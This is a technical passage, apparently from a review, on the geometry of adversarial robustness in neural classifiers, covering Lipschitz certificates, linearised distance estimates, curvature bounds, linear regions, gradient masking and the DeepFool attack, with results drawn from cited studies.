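Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024) prove a local version in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*. The largest singular value of the Jacobian J, the matrix of first derivatives of φ, is the fastest rate at which the embedding can change per unit of input change. The paper replaces L with the largest such rate within a distance R of x. This is often much smaller than L, but the guarantee then covers only input changes of size up to R.

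Searching a whole ball for the largest rate takes a lot of computation, so in training they instead penalise the largest singular values of the hidden layers, but not those of the head. On handwritten digits, this increased the distance to a label change more than penalising every layer did, and it reduced accuracy less. This may be because, according to the formula, rescaling the head's weights leaves the distance unchanged when there are no biases.

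Most work on certified networks bounds the logits directly. If the map from input to logits is L-Lipschitz, *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the certified radius as the gap between the top two logits divided by √2·L. The √2 is the length of the vector with a 1 for one of those classes and a −1 for the other, whose dot product with the logits is the gap. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) covers other norms. For the norm that measures the largest absolute change, the √2 becomes 2.

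The version with weight differences certifies a radius at least as large as the logit version does if the logit bound is the feature extractor's constant times the largest singular value of W. In the example with h = (4, 1), that singular value is 2.92. If the feature extractor's constant is 1, the logit version certifies a radius of 0.121 and the version with weight differences certifies 0.316.

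### How loose the guarantee is

A useful L is hard to find for an ordinary network. A linear layer's constant is its largest singular value, a rectifier's is 1, and the product over all layers is a valid bound. This bound is usually far too large because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies two features by 2 and 0.5, and the next multiplies them by 0.5 and 2. Together they change nothing, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 4 for one such pair of layers and over a million for ten.

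A better estimate of L doesn't help much if the network really is that sensitive. Brau and colleagues plot the gap around one CIFAR-10 image for a standard ResNet-56 and for a network built to be 1-Lipschitz. The ResNet's gap fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24, more than three times that distance, even though this radius implies a gap of only 0.34.

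Researchers get useful certificates by building the constraint into the network, usually with weight matrices whose singular values are all 1, and training for large gaps. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this approach to two billion parameters. The table compares their results with those they list for BRONet, a 2025 design. An image counts as certified if the network classifies it correctly and the label is guaranteed not to change under any perturbation up to the stated radius.

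| Model and test set | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, CIFAR-10 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt with generated training images, CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| BRONet with generated training images, ImageNet | 52.3% | 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt, ImageNet | 57.0% | 41.2% | – |

These radii are small. A change of 0.14 spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image alters each by about two-thirds of one brightness step out of 255. A separate LipNeXt model, trained for a radius of 1 on ImageNet, certified 22.4% of the images and classified 41.0% correctly. Each certified percentage is a lower bound on the share of robust images, because an image without a certificate may still be robust.

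A transformer may have no finite L. Standard attention multiplies the input by functions of that same input, so its sensitivity grows without limit as the input grows. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

The certificates also depend on correct arithmetic. The power method, a common way to estimate a largest singular value, approaches it from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a program certified 98.42% of handwritten-digit test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded more often than that percentage allows. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) presents a certifier that accounts for rounding. On most of the models tested, but not for CIFAR-10, it certifies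 nearly as many correctly classified inputs as certification that ignores rounding.

### The cheapest embedding change is not the shortest

Near x, a small input change δ_x moves the embedding by about Jδ_x. Producing a chosen embedding change d therefore means solving Jδ_x = d. As with Aδ = g, the pseudoinverse gives the shortest solution, J†d. If J has full row rank, its squared length is

dᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d.

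This expression measures an embedding change by the size of the input change it requires, and Tondi and colleagues' JMA attack minimises the same distance. As in the SVD formula for A†g, weak directions require larger changes. Here, the weak directions are those in which the feature extractor's output barely responds to its input.

An attacker who wants class t to overtake class y doesn't need any particular d. With v = w_t − w_y, the requirement is v·(Jδ_x) ≥ gap, which is the same as (Jᵀv)·δ_x ≥ gap. This is the pairwise problem with Jᵀv in place of v, so the shortest input change is

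δ_x = gap · Jᵀv / ‖Jᵀv‖²,

with length gap / ‖Jᵀv‖. It changes the embedding by gap · JJᵀv / ‖Jᵀv‖², which is parallel to v only when v is an eigenvector of JJᵀ. The vector Jᵀv is the gradient of the logit gap with respect to the input, the "speed" that MALT uses to rank targets. When the target has to beat every class, the earlier quadratic programme applies with AJ in place of A.

Suppose the linear map J = diag(1, 0.1) produces the example's embedding from two inputs, copying the first and multiplying the second by 0.1. Class 3's score is 0.5 below class 1's, and v = (−0.5, 1.5).

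| | Shortest embedding change | Cheapest embedding change |
|---|---|---|
| Change in embedding | (−0.1, 0.3) | (−0.917, 0.028) |
| Length in embedding | 0.316 | 0.918 |
| Change in input | (−0.1, 3) | (−0.917, 0.275) |
| Length in input | 3.002 | 0.958 |

The smallest input change that reaches the decision boundary moves the embedding almost three times as far as the shortest embedding change, but it is less than a third of the size of the input change needed to produce that shortest one. An attacker who first found the nearest boundary point in the embedding and then looked for an input to match it would overestimate the network's robustness threefold. The Lipschitz guarantee underestimates it. Here L = 1, so the certified radius is 0.316, about a third of the true distance.

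### Does a longer embedding change need a longer input change?

Sridhar's argument that concept-level robustness carries over to the pixels relies on a theorem called monotonic robustness transfer. The theorem compares the shortest input changes that produce two concept changes of different lengths. It states that if J has full rank, the longer concept change needs a longer input change, and the two input lengths differ by at least the difference between the concept lengths divided by L.

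The map diag(1, 0.1), which has full rank and L = 1, is a counterexample to the theorem. The embedding change (0, 1) requires the input change (0, 10), which has length 10. The embedding change (2, 0) is twice as long but requires an input change of length 2. According to the theorem, the second input change should be longer than the first by at least 1, but it is shorter by 8. Both changes satisfy the r/L bound. The theorem doesn't follow from that bound, because the difference between two lower bounds doesn't bound the difference between the actual lengths.

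With the same numbers, a defence could backfire. Suppose an embedding at the origin is 1 away from its only boundary, in the direction of the second feature. A defence retrains the head so that the boundary is 2 away, in the direction of the first feature. This doubles the distance in the embedding but reduces the distance in the input from 10 to 2.

Sridhar's model probably has this kind of uneven sensitivity. It computes its concept values with a sigmoid, whose slope at a value c is c(1 − c). A concept at 0.5 therefore responds about ten times as strongly as one at 0.026, even if the scores passed to the sigmoid respond equally to the pixels.

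For a linear map, the longer of two embedding changes is certain to require a larger input change only if the ratio of their lengths exceeds the map's condition number, which is 10 here. The theorem does hold for two changes in the same direction, and for maps that stretch all directions equally. Neither condition fits a comparison between two trained models, because their boundaries may lie in different directions and their feature extractors may differ.

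SPECTRA also does little to control L. Because it computes distances at the annotators' concept values, its distance term influences the feature extractor only through the head. If training doubled both r and L, the guarantee r/L wouldn't change.

### Embeddings that no input has

Some changes in the embedding cannot be produced by any change in the input. In networks such as ResNet-50, each feature of the embedding is an average of rectifier outputs, so it cannot be negative. In the three-class example, the pseudoinverse step to class 1 with a margin of 0.25 ended at (−0.0625, −0.1875), which such a network could not produce. Adding the constraint h + δ ≥ 0 to the quadratic programme rules out points with negative features, but some of the remaining points may still have no matching input.

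CLIP normalises its embeddings to length one, so they all lie on a sphere, and a straight step to a flat boundary ends inside it, where no input can place the embedding. If the classifier has no biases, scaling the endpoint back to length one keeps the classes tied. The step to the rescaled point is at most √2 times as long as the straight step, and only 3.5% longer when the straight step has length 0.5. Normalisation also stops J from having full row rank, because no input change can move the embedding directly outwards. The formula with (JJᵀ)⁻¹ then fails, and J† is needed instead.

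More generally, J may have a low rank because an earlier layer is narrow or because many rectifiers output zero for the given input. If d has a component outside the column space of J, no small input change produces d to first order. The input change J†d produces only the reachable part of d, which may not flip the label. A different step in the embedding may still change the label easily. For example, with J = diag(1, 0), the step (−0.1, 0.3) is unreachable, but (−1, 0) also brings class 3 level with class 1 and needs an input change of length 1. To first order, an attack on a pair of classes is impossible only when Jᵀv is zero.

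Limits on the input can also make an embedding change impossible. If both inputs to the map diag(1, 0.1) must stay between 0 and 1, as pixel values do, the second feature can vary by only 0.1, so the embedding change (0, 1) is impossible even though J has full rank. Text is more restrictive because there are finitely many token sequences of a given length. Their embeddings are therefore isolated points, and a derivative with respect to the text doesn't exist without some continuous approximation.

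### From a target embedding to an image

QuadAttacK, the ranking attack by Paniagua and colleagues, searches for an image without ever computing J†. It repeats the following steps, usually 30 or 60 times:

1. Compute the embedding of the current image.
2. Solve a quadratic programme for the nearest embedding that satisfies the ranking constraints.
3. Take one gradient step on the pixels to reduce the distance to that embedding, with a penalty on the size of the perturbation.
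4. Clip the pixels to their valid range.

(The paper's text describes the distance in step 3 as squared, while its update formula leaves it unsquared. The direction is the same either way, but the balance with the size penalty differs.)

The programme minimises the size of the change in the embedding, not in the pixels, but the gradient step partly corrects for this. If d is the difference between the target embedding and the current one, the step on the pixels is along Jᵀd, before the size penalty and the optimiser's momentum alter it. When only one rival constrains the solution, d is a multiple of v, so Jᵀd points in the input direction that requires the smallest pixel change. In the example, the first step would be along (−0.1, 0.03), whereas J†d is (−0.1, 3). With several constraints, Jᵀd generally differs from the direction requiring the smallest pixel change, and solving the programme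 again at every step lets the target move as the image changes.

ResNet-50's features are non-negative, but the programme doesn't enforce this, so it may return an embedding that no image has. The attack can still succeed, because the image only has to satisfy the ranking constraints, not match the target embedding.

Paniagua and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, with five random sets of targets for each image. For a single target, they compared it with adversarial distillation and with an extension of the C&W attack, which penalises violated constraints on the logits. All three succeeded in at least about 99% of trials. The table gives the average Euclidean length of the perturbations after 30 steps.

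| Network | C&W | Adversarial distillation | QuadAttacK |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.53 | 1.48 | 1.44 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.41 | 1.36 | 1.26 |
| ViT-B | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.52 |

Solving the embedding problem exactly therefore made little difference to the pixel perturbation for a single label, and the result was slightly worse on ViT-B. It was also slower on ResNet-50, where QuadAttacK ran 2.5 steps per second and adversarial distillation ran 32.

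The difficulty of finding an image is clearer with longer lists of targets. For 20 ordered targets and 60 steps, QuadAttacK succeeded in 25.5% of trials on ResNet-50 and 59.6% on ViT-B. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so unless its class vectors are linearly dependent, every ordering of the classes has an embedding that produces it. The failures on ResNet-50 therefore probably came from the search for an image or from the limits on which embeddings images can have, though they don't show that no suitable image exists.

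The measured lengths also depend on how thorough the search is. For ten targets on ResNet-50, the average perturbation had a length of 5.06 after one run of 60 steps. Trying nine settings of the trade-off between success and size reduced the average to 1.94.

### The same geometry in text

For text, the Euclidean length of an input change has no obvious meaning. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) measures a change by how far it moves the embedding of a second model, the proxy, which places sentences with similar meanings close together. An attacker looks for a paraphrase that barely moves the proxy's embedding but changes the label that the attacked model assigns.

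They describe paraphrases near a given sentence by continuous coordinates u. Let J be the Jacobian of the attacked model's embedding with respect to u, J_P the proxy's Jacobian, and B = J_PᵀJ_P, so that the squared proxy distance is about uᵀBu. If v is the weight difference between two classes, the smallest proxy distance that closes the gap in the linearised model is

gap / √(vᵀJB⁻¹Jᵀv).

When B is the identity matrix, this reduces to gap / ‖Jᵀv‖.

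The generalised eigenvalues are the numbers λ for which JᵀJu = λBu has a nonzero solution u. The largest is the greatest ratio of the attacked model's squared embedding movement to squared proxy distance. Its square root acts as a local Lipschitz constant. Dividing the embedding's distance to the boundary by this constant gives a lower bound, within the linearised model, on the proxy distance needed to reach the boundary. If some direction moves the attacked embedding but not the proxy's, the ratio has no finite maximum. To avoid this, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari add a small multiple of the identity matrix to B.

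They tested the theory on FinBERT, which labels financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral, and used a Sentence-BERT model as the proxy. They started with 200 sentences whose sentiment all annotators agreed on, and kept the 190 that FinBERT labelled correctly. They built the coordinates in two ways. The first replaced each word or word fragment with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary and varied the mixtures in 32 random directions. The second combined the embedding changes produced by real paraphrases. A typical sentence had 35 paraphrases.

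The Lipschitz bound was loose even with the exact local constant, because the direction in which the embedding moved fastest was mostly irrelevant to the classification. The squared movement in that direction was typically about 110 times the squared movement towards FinBERT's decision boundary with the mixtures, and about 30 times with the paraphrases. Taking square roots, the guarantee was typically about 11 times smaller than the distance at which the linearised model changed its label with the mixtures, and about 5 times smaller with the paraphrases.

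The paraphrase experiment also shows the effect of discrete inputs. At the largest proxy distances tested, the linearised model predicted that 97% of the sentences could be flipped, but a search through all the generated paraphrases flipped only 39%. No paraphrase was closer to its original than about 0.25, so the search could find nothing below that distance. Part of the difference between the two percentages comes from error in the linear approximation. But the paraphrases were also sparse along the relevant direction, where the largest gap between neighbouring candidates was typically 83% of the permitted distance.

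A paraphrase that flips the label proves that the sentence is vulnerable, but a failed search is inconclusive because an untried paraphrase might flip it. The linearised distance was still useful for ranking sentences by vulnerability. In pairs where only one sentence had its label flipped by a paraphrase within the median distance, it identified that sentence 91% of the time.

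## How far does the linear approximation of a deep network hold?

The linearised distance is the score divided by the slope, both measured at the current input. The score is the predicted class's lead over a rival, and the slope is the length of the score's gradient. The result is the distance at which the lead would reach zero if the slope stayed constant. In a deep network the slope changes, so the estimate can be too long or too short. Two functions of a single input x show both errors. In each, the label flips when the score reaches zero.

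| Score | Starting point | Score there | Slope there | Linearised distance | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − x² | x = 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| e^(−x) − 0.1 | x = 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 2.30 |

The parabola gets steeper as x grows, so it reaches zero before the point estimated from its initial slope. The exponential flattens out and doesn't reach zero until x = ln 10, more than two and a half times the estimated distance.

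Linearising a nonlinear head can overestimate the minimal perturbation. For the parabola, the linear estimate is 0.75, but a move of 0.5 flips the label. This contradicts Sridhar, who recommends linearising such heads and says that doing so provides "conservative lower bounds on the true minimal perturbation". Sridhar argues from Taylor's theorem that the error grows with the square of the perturbation, which is right for smooth heads but doesn't determine the error's sign. Sridhar also reports that linear attacks succeeded on nonlinear classifiers more than 85% of the time. These successes count against the lower-bound claim, because a step that flips the label can't be shorter than the true minimum and is usually longer.

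### Which way the estimate errs

Yueksel (2026), in *The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse*, studies the linear step as advice to people a classifier has rejected, for example for a loan. A rejected person has a negative score, and the advice is to change their features along the gradient by the linearised distance d. By Taylor's theorem, the score after this step is about ½κd², where κ is the second derivative of the score along the step. The person therefore crosses the boundary if κ is positive, but falls short and is rejected again if κ is negative.

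We reverse the sign of each score to apply this to the two examples. The parabola becomes x² − 1, with κ = 2, and the step of 0.75 ends at a score of 0.56, past zero. The exponential becomes 0.1 − e^(−x), with κ = −1, and the step of 0.9 ends at a score of −0.31, short of zero.

Across 80 small models, the share of rejected people for whom the step reached the boundary correlated at 0.985 with the share who had positive curvature. Reducing the size of the error didn't always help. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the linearised distance of an ordinary model differed from the actual crossing distance by 0.070 on average, and the step reached the boundary for 74% of rejected people. Training with a spectral-norm penalty cut the average error to 0.021, but most of the estimates were then slightly too short, so the step reached the boundary for only 11%, with large differences between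 training runs.

Yueksel proves that no formula based only on the score and slope can avoid this problem. Suppose the score is 0.4 away from zero and the slope is 1, so the linearised distance is 0.4. If the score bends towards the boundary with a curvature of 1, the crossing is at 0.342. If it bends away with the same curvature, the crossing is at 0.553. A rule that uses only the score and slope gives the same step in both cases, so it either falls short of the boundary in the second case or overshoots it by at least 0.211 in the first.

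Evaluating the score once more, at the end of the linear step, gives an estimate of the curvature. For the parabola, a quadratic fitted to the three measurements reaches zero at exactly the right distance, 0.5. For the exponential, the fitted quadratic never reaches zero, and the linear step is too long, relative to the curvature, for Yueksel's guarantees to apply.

### A lower bound that does hold

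A limit on the curvature turns the linear estimate into a guarantee. Let s be the score at x and q the slope there, and suppose that the gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023), in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, start from a standard inequality: after a move of length r, the score differs from its linear prediction by at most ½Mr². The linear prediction itself can't fall by more than qr, so the score is at least

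s − qr − ½Mr².

The label can't flip while this is positive. Solving for the point where it reaches zero shows that a flip needs a length of at least

r = (−q + √(q² + 2Ms)) / M.

The bound can also be written as 2s / (q + √(q² + 2Ms)), which works even when M is zero. This form shows that the bound never exceeds the linearised distance s/q and approaches it as M shrinks.

For the parabola, s = 0.75, q = 1 and M = 2, so the bound is (−1 + √4) / 2 = 0.5, which is the true distance. The bound is exact because the parabola bends towards zero at the maximum rate all the way.

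Only bending towards zero can bring the boundary nearer, so M needs to limit only that kind of curvature. The exponential never bends towards zero, so we can set M = 0, and the bound is the linearised distance, 0.9. Sridhar's claim is correct for scores like this one, whose graph never drops below its tangent, but training a nonlinear head does not ensure that its scores have this shape.

When the predicted class has several rivals, its lead over each has its own score, slope and curvature limit, and the smallest of the resulting bounds applies to any change of label. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) combines a related set of bounds in this way, but measures curvature only within a ball around the input, so its guarantee can't extend beyond that ball. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) derives a lower and an upper bound by treating the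 training loss as exactly quadratic near the input, and concludes that lower curvature makes a classifier more robust, all else equal.

An upper bound instead requires that the score not flatten out before it reaches zero. Dohmatob and colleagues use the fact that if the slope is at least β wherever the score is positive, the boundary is at most s/β away. The exponential's slope never falls below 0.1 before the crossing, so its boundary is at most 9 away, which is about four times the true distance. The parabola's slope is zero at x = 0, so this condition gives no bound for it.

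M is hard to find for a deep network because it has to limit the curvature at every point the perturbation might reach, not just at x. Networks built from rectifiers have no finite M because their gradient jumps.

### Linear regions and their walls

A rectifier is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. If we fix which rectifiers are on, the network is a linear map plus a constant. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) describes how these on/off patterns divide the input space into finitely many convex polyhedra, called linear regions, with one such map for each. The boundaries between regions are where some rectifier's input is zero.

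Suppose the score is 1 − x − 3·max(0, x − 0.2), which has a wall at x = 0.2. At x = 0 the score is 1, the slope is −1 and the second derivative is zero, so the linearised distance is 1. But the slope changes to −4 at the wall, so the score reaches zero at x = 0.4. Setting M = 0 because the curvature is zero at the starting point would give a false guarantee. If the −3 is replaced with +0.9, the slope beyond the wall is −0.1 and the score reaches zero at x = 8.2.

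The linear answer is exact when the length r of the linear step is less than the distance to every wall of the region. Inside the region, each rectifier's input is a linear function of x plus a constant, so the distance to its wall is the absolute value of that input divided by the length of its gradient, as in the pairwise formula. When the condition holds, no perturbation of length r or less can leave the region, so the network equals its linearisation everywhere within distance r of x. The linear step therefore reaches the decision boundary, and no shorter perturbation does.

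A weaker condition is that the step ends in the starting region. Because the region is convex, the whole step then stays inside it and works as predicted. But the region's boundary may be closer in another direction, and a shorter step across it may change the classification, so the linearised distance is only an upper bound on the true minimum.

Armenta tested this weaker condition on three networks trained on ImageNet: ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet. For each of 54 combinations of network, image, source class and target class, Armenta used a linear programme to find the smallest pixel change that would put the target's logit 0.1 above the source's in the linearised network. None of the 54 changes stayed in its region, and none raised the target's logit above the source's in the real network. In one case, a change meant to switch the classification from golden retriever to tiger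 cat left the retriever's logit at 14.77 and the cat's at 2.27.

The choice of norm probably made these failures more likely. Armenta minimised the sum of absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm), not the Euclidean length. The smallest perturbation by that measure changes the pixel value with the largest effect until it reaches its limit, then changes the value with the next largest effect. For the retriever, the sum was 128.0 and the Euclidean length was 18.7, so at least 47 of the 150,528 pixel values changed. At least one moved across most of the brightness range. A minimum Euclidean step would spread the change over nearly all the values and move each far less. The experiment also used only three images per network, and Armenta no longer has the records of the individual runs.

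Leaving the region is also weak evidence that the linear approximation is inaccurate. A large network has so many rectifiers that even a tiny perturbation is likely to switch a few of them, and each switch may have little effect. The approximation's accuracy depends more on how quickly the gradient changes as these switches add up.

### Measurements on trained networks

*How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak et al., 2026) tests the linear approximation in seven image encoders, networks that turn a picture into an embedding, including ResNet-50, CLIP and DINOv2. The researchers perturbed 1,000 ImageNet pictures in various directions and compared how the embedding moved with what the Jacobian J predicts. They recorded the perturbation size at which either the squared length of the movement or the cosine that measures its direction was first off by more than about 10%.

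They report perturbation sizes in grey levels, where one grey level is a root-mean-square change of one brightness step out of 255. For these pictures, that is a Euclidean length of about 1.52 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. In random directions, the median size at which the linear prediction failed ranged from 0.05 grey levels for CLIP to 0.31 for DINOv2. Saving a picture in an ordinary 8-bit format rounds it to whole brightness steps, which introduces an error of about 0.29 grey levels. This error is larger than the median failure size for six of the seven encoders.

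The approximation failed at even smaller perturbations in the direction to which the embedding is most sensitive, the one with J's largest singular value. For four encoders, including ResNet-50 and CLIP, the median size at which it failed was at or below the smallest tested, 0.0066 grey levels. Even the smallest perturbations in this direction moved the embedding less than J predicted. In random directions, the embedding moved farther than predicted under small perturbations and less far under larger ones. One reason for a shortfall is that the embedding's path bends, so later movements partly cancel earlier ones even if each is as large as expected.

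Flipping the label can easily require a larger perturbation than this. Yan, Guo and Zhang's baseline ResNet for ImageNet needed an average perturbation of 0.163% of the image's length, or roughly 0.1 to 0.2 grey levels, depending on how they scaled the pixels. That is comparable with the range of the approximation in random directions and far beyond its range in the most sensitive direction. The comparison is rough because the networks differ and the shortest path to a boundary doesn't exactly follow either kind of direction. Szymkowiak and colleagues also tested the approximation along the steps that two published methods take. ODIN, which uses a gradient step to help detect unfamiliar inputs, stepped outside the approximation's range. DeepFool, which repeats the linear step, tended to need more repetitions on images where that range was shorter.

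*Neural Expansion* (2026) reports a similar difference between directions in small networks trained on handwritten digits. It measured how far an input could move before the cosine between the real output and its linear approximation fell below 0.95. In the trained network, this distance was about 0.4 in the most sensitive directions and 1.2 in the least sensitive. Before training, it was between 0.2 and 0.4 in every direction. The cosine does not depend on length, so the test would not detect an output that moved in the right direction by the wrong amount.

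Szymkowiak and colleagues found that the range of the linear approximation shrank in inverse proportion to the number of layers in untrained ResNets for CIFAR-10. After training, the range was nearly the same at every depth.

### Ranking targets asks less than hitting a boundary

Melamed and colleagues argue, more optimistically, that networks are almost linear at the typical distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example, and their attack MALT depends on this. That distance lies between the scale of a single linear region, where a rectifier network is exactly linear, and the largest scale, where it is highly nonlinear.

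They prove a version of this for a two-layer network that separates two classes. The theorem makes several assumptions:

- the training inputs all lie in a flat subspace with fewer dimensions than the input space;
- the first layer starts from random weights, and only that layer learns;
- the activation function is smooth, and its slope never falls below some β > 0;
- the perturbation is perpendicular to the subspace that contains the data.

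An exact rectifier doesn't qualify, because its slope jumps and is zero when the rectifier is off. The assumption about the data matters because each training update to a first-layer weight vector is a combination of training inputs, so training never changes the part of the weights perpendicular to the data. That part keeps its random initial values. The theorem shows that the perpendicular part of the gradient changes little, relative to its own length, over distances much smaller than the square root of the number of perpendicular dimensions.

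The theorem's constants are large, so its bounds are useful only in very high dimensions. Suppose images have 3,072 values, with 3,000 perpendicular dimensions, 3,000 hidden units, β = 1, an activation whose slope changes by at most 1 per unit, and a 1% chance of failure for each bound. The theorem then limits the change in the gradient over a distance of 1 to about 1.33 but guarantees a gradient length of only 0.96, so the gradient could still reverse direction. With 150,000 perpendicular dimensions and as many hidden units, the limit falls to about 0.21.

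The measurements are therefore more informative than the theorem. Melamed and colleagues tested one network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and one on ImageNet. They moved each test image in 100 small steps, up to a maximum change per pixel of 8/255 for CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The gradient hardly changed when they moved the images in random directions. When they moved them in the direction of the gradient, each step changed the gradient only slightly, but the changes accumulated. The average total relative change was nearly the same for both datasets, although ImageNet images have almost 50 times as many values. The researchers take this as support for near-linearity, but their definition requires the relative change to shrink as the dimension grows.

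They also plotted logits along the path from an image to its adversarial example, and the linear approximation was close in most of the plots. The paths looked less straight for one of the images on which AutoAttack had failed.

These results conflict less with those of Szymkowiak and colleagues than they seem to. Melamed and colleagues tested networks trained to resist attacks, which may well be closer to linear than ordinary ones, since earlier work found that enforcing linearity makes networks more robust. The seven encoders had no such training. The two groups also use different standards. Szymkowiak and colleagues end the linear range at a 10% error in the embedding, while Melamed and colleagues only need the ranking of target classes to be preserved.

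The linear approximation can rank targets correctly even when its distance estimates are far off. If every linearised distance were half the true one, the targets would be in the right order, but every linear step would be too short to reach its target. More generally, suppose each true distance is within a factor k of its estimate in either direction. Two targets are then certain to be in the right order if their estimates differ by a factor of more than k², which is 2.25 for k = 1.5.

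MALT can succeed even when it ranks some classes in the wrong order, because only one vulnerable class has to be among the nine it attacks. On one ImageNet network, successful attacks were more concentrated on the top-ranked target under MALT's ranking than under a ranking by logit. For each of the nine classes, MALT searches for the boundary with 100 gradient steps, so the linear estimate does not have to provide the perturbation. Armenta's linear programmes had to produce a perturbation that crossed the boundary in a single step.

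### Distance estimates with a proven error

One way to improve the estimate is to keep the direction of the gradient but measure the length. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, follow the gradient line from x and search for the distance t at which the score first reaches zero. Since that point is on the boundary, the true distance d can't exceed t. They prove that, close enough to the boundary,

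t/ρ < d ≤ t

for any chosen ρ between √2 and 2. The argument is that near the boundary the gradient at x points almost the same way as the gradient at the nearest boundary point. The boundary is also nearly flat there, so the line can't travel far before hitting it.

How close an input must be to the boundary for the inequality to hold depends on the network. For ρ = 1.461, the inequality holds up to a distance of at least 0.135 times the smallest gradient length divided by the largest curvature, both taken over a neighbourhood of the boundary. A linear score has zero curvature, so there is no limit. The proof also assumes that the score is infinitely smooth and that its gradient never vanishes on the boundary. Rectifier networks aren't smooth, and Brau and colleagues treat them as approximations of smooth functions.

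Nobody can calculate this radius for a real network, so the researchers estimated it from data. They treated the smallest distance found by any of three search methods as the true distance. They then took a random 60% of the test images, found those where t exceeded 1.461 times the true distance, and used the shortest true distance among them as the estimated radius.

| Dataset | Average t | Average d | Estimated radius | Lower bound too high within the radius |
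|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.467 | 1.172 | 0.59 | 2 of 970 images |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.385 | 0.255 | 0.08 | 1 of 715 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.483 | 0.283 | 0.13 | 1 of 852 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 1.667 | 1.204 | 0.58 | 4 of 745 |

The lower bound t/1.461 was almost always valid within the radius, partly because the radius was estimated from many of the same images. The few failures show that an estimated radius doesn't guarantee the bound, and a better search might find shorter flips that reveal more failures. The radius covers only the most fragile decisions, between 11% and 16% of the images in the comparison. For these, the method needs only one gradient per rival class and about 16 further evaluations of the network.

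### Large distances from flat gradients

Rescaling a score in a way that flattens high values can increase the linearised distance without moving the boundary, because it reduces the slope far more than the score. If we replace the parabola's score s with tanh(5s), every label stays the same and the boundary is still 0.5 away from x = 0.5. At that point, the new score is 0.999 and its slope is 0.011, so the linearised distance rises from 0.75 to 90. Multiplying the score by a constant, by contrast, leaves the linearised distance unchanged.

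Yueksel proves that multiplication by a positive constant is the only smooth, increasing rescaling that preserves the linearised distance at every score. On three standard datasets about people, the success rate of the linear step ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the rescaling, even though no decisions changed.

Softmax has this flattening effect. For a linear head with two classes, dividing the logit gap by the slope gives the exact distance to the boundary. If we use the difference between the two probabilities instead, the estimate is too large by a factor of sinh(gap)/gap. With a gap of 1 the factor is 1.18, but with a gap of 10 it is about 1,100. This is a strong reason to linearise logits rather than probabilities.

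This problem is known as gradient masking. The gradients become too small or too erratic to guide an attack, while adversarial examples remain just as close. Training can cause this by accident, because a loss that rewards a large linearised distance can fall either when the boundary moves away or when the score becomes flat around the training examples.

Rescaling does not change the distance t that Brau and colleagues measure, because t depends only on the gradient's direction and where the score changes sign. The distance can still be far too long if the gradient points the wrong way. Attacks that don't use gradients, such as Square in AutoAttack, provide a separate check. Brooks and colleagues' best network held up far better against one gradient attack than against AutoAttack's full set, which is the kind of difference that gradient masking would produce.

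## Does repeating the linear step find the true minimum?

Repeating the step usually finds a point close to the decision boundary, but not necessarily the boundary point nearest the original embedding. If a linear step misses the boundary because the gradient changed along the way, the obvious remedy is to linearise again at the new point and take another step. DeepFool popularised this in 2015, and more recent attacks still rely on it.

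### DeepFool's loop

In each round, DeepFool does the following:

1. Compute the logits and their gradients at the current image.
2. For every rival, divide the predicted class's lead by the length of that lead's gradient.
3. Take the pairwise step towards the rival with the smallest ratio.
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, start again from the new image.

The perturbation is the sum of all the steps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that with two classes, the loop is a form of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero.

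Newton's method can approach a zero without crossing it. For the score e^(−x) − 0.1, starting at x = 0, the loop produces 0.9, 1.65, 2.13, 2.29 and 2.3025. The boundary is at 2.3026, so the label hasn't changed. This is why DeepFool lengthens the final perturbation by 2%, which here gives 2.35. For the earlier parabola, 1 − x², the first step overshoots the boundary, and DeepFool stops there without correcting the excess.

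Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured each perturbation's length relative to the image's length. They compared DeepFool with a slower optimisation method and with the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step that changes every pixel by the same amount.

| Network and dataset | DeepFool | Slower optimisation | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
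| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.13 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | – | 0.035 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | – | 0.047 |

DeepFool typically needed fewer than three rounds. On Network in Network it took 1.1 seconds per image, compared with more than 50 for the slower method. The comparison with the fast gradient sign method is less fair because that method used a single step size for all images. The step was large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, so it was larger than most images needed.

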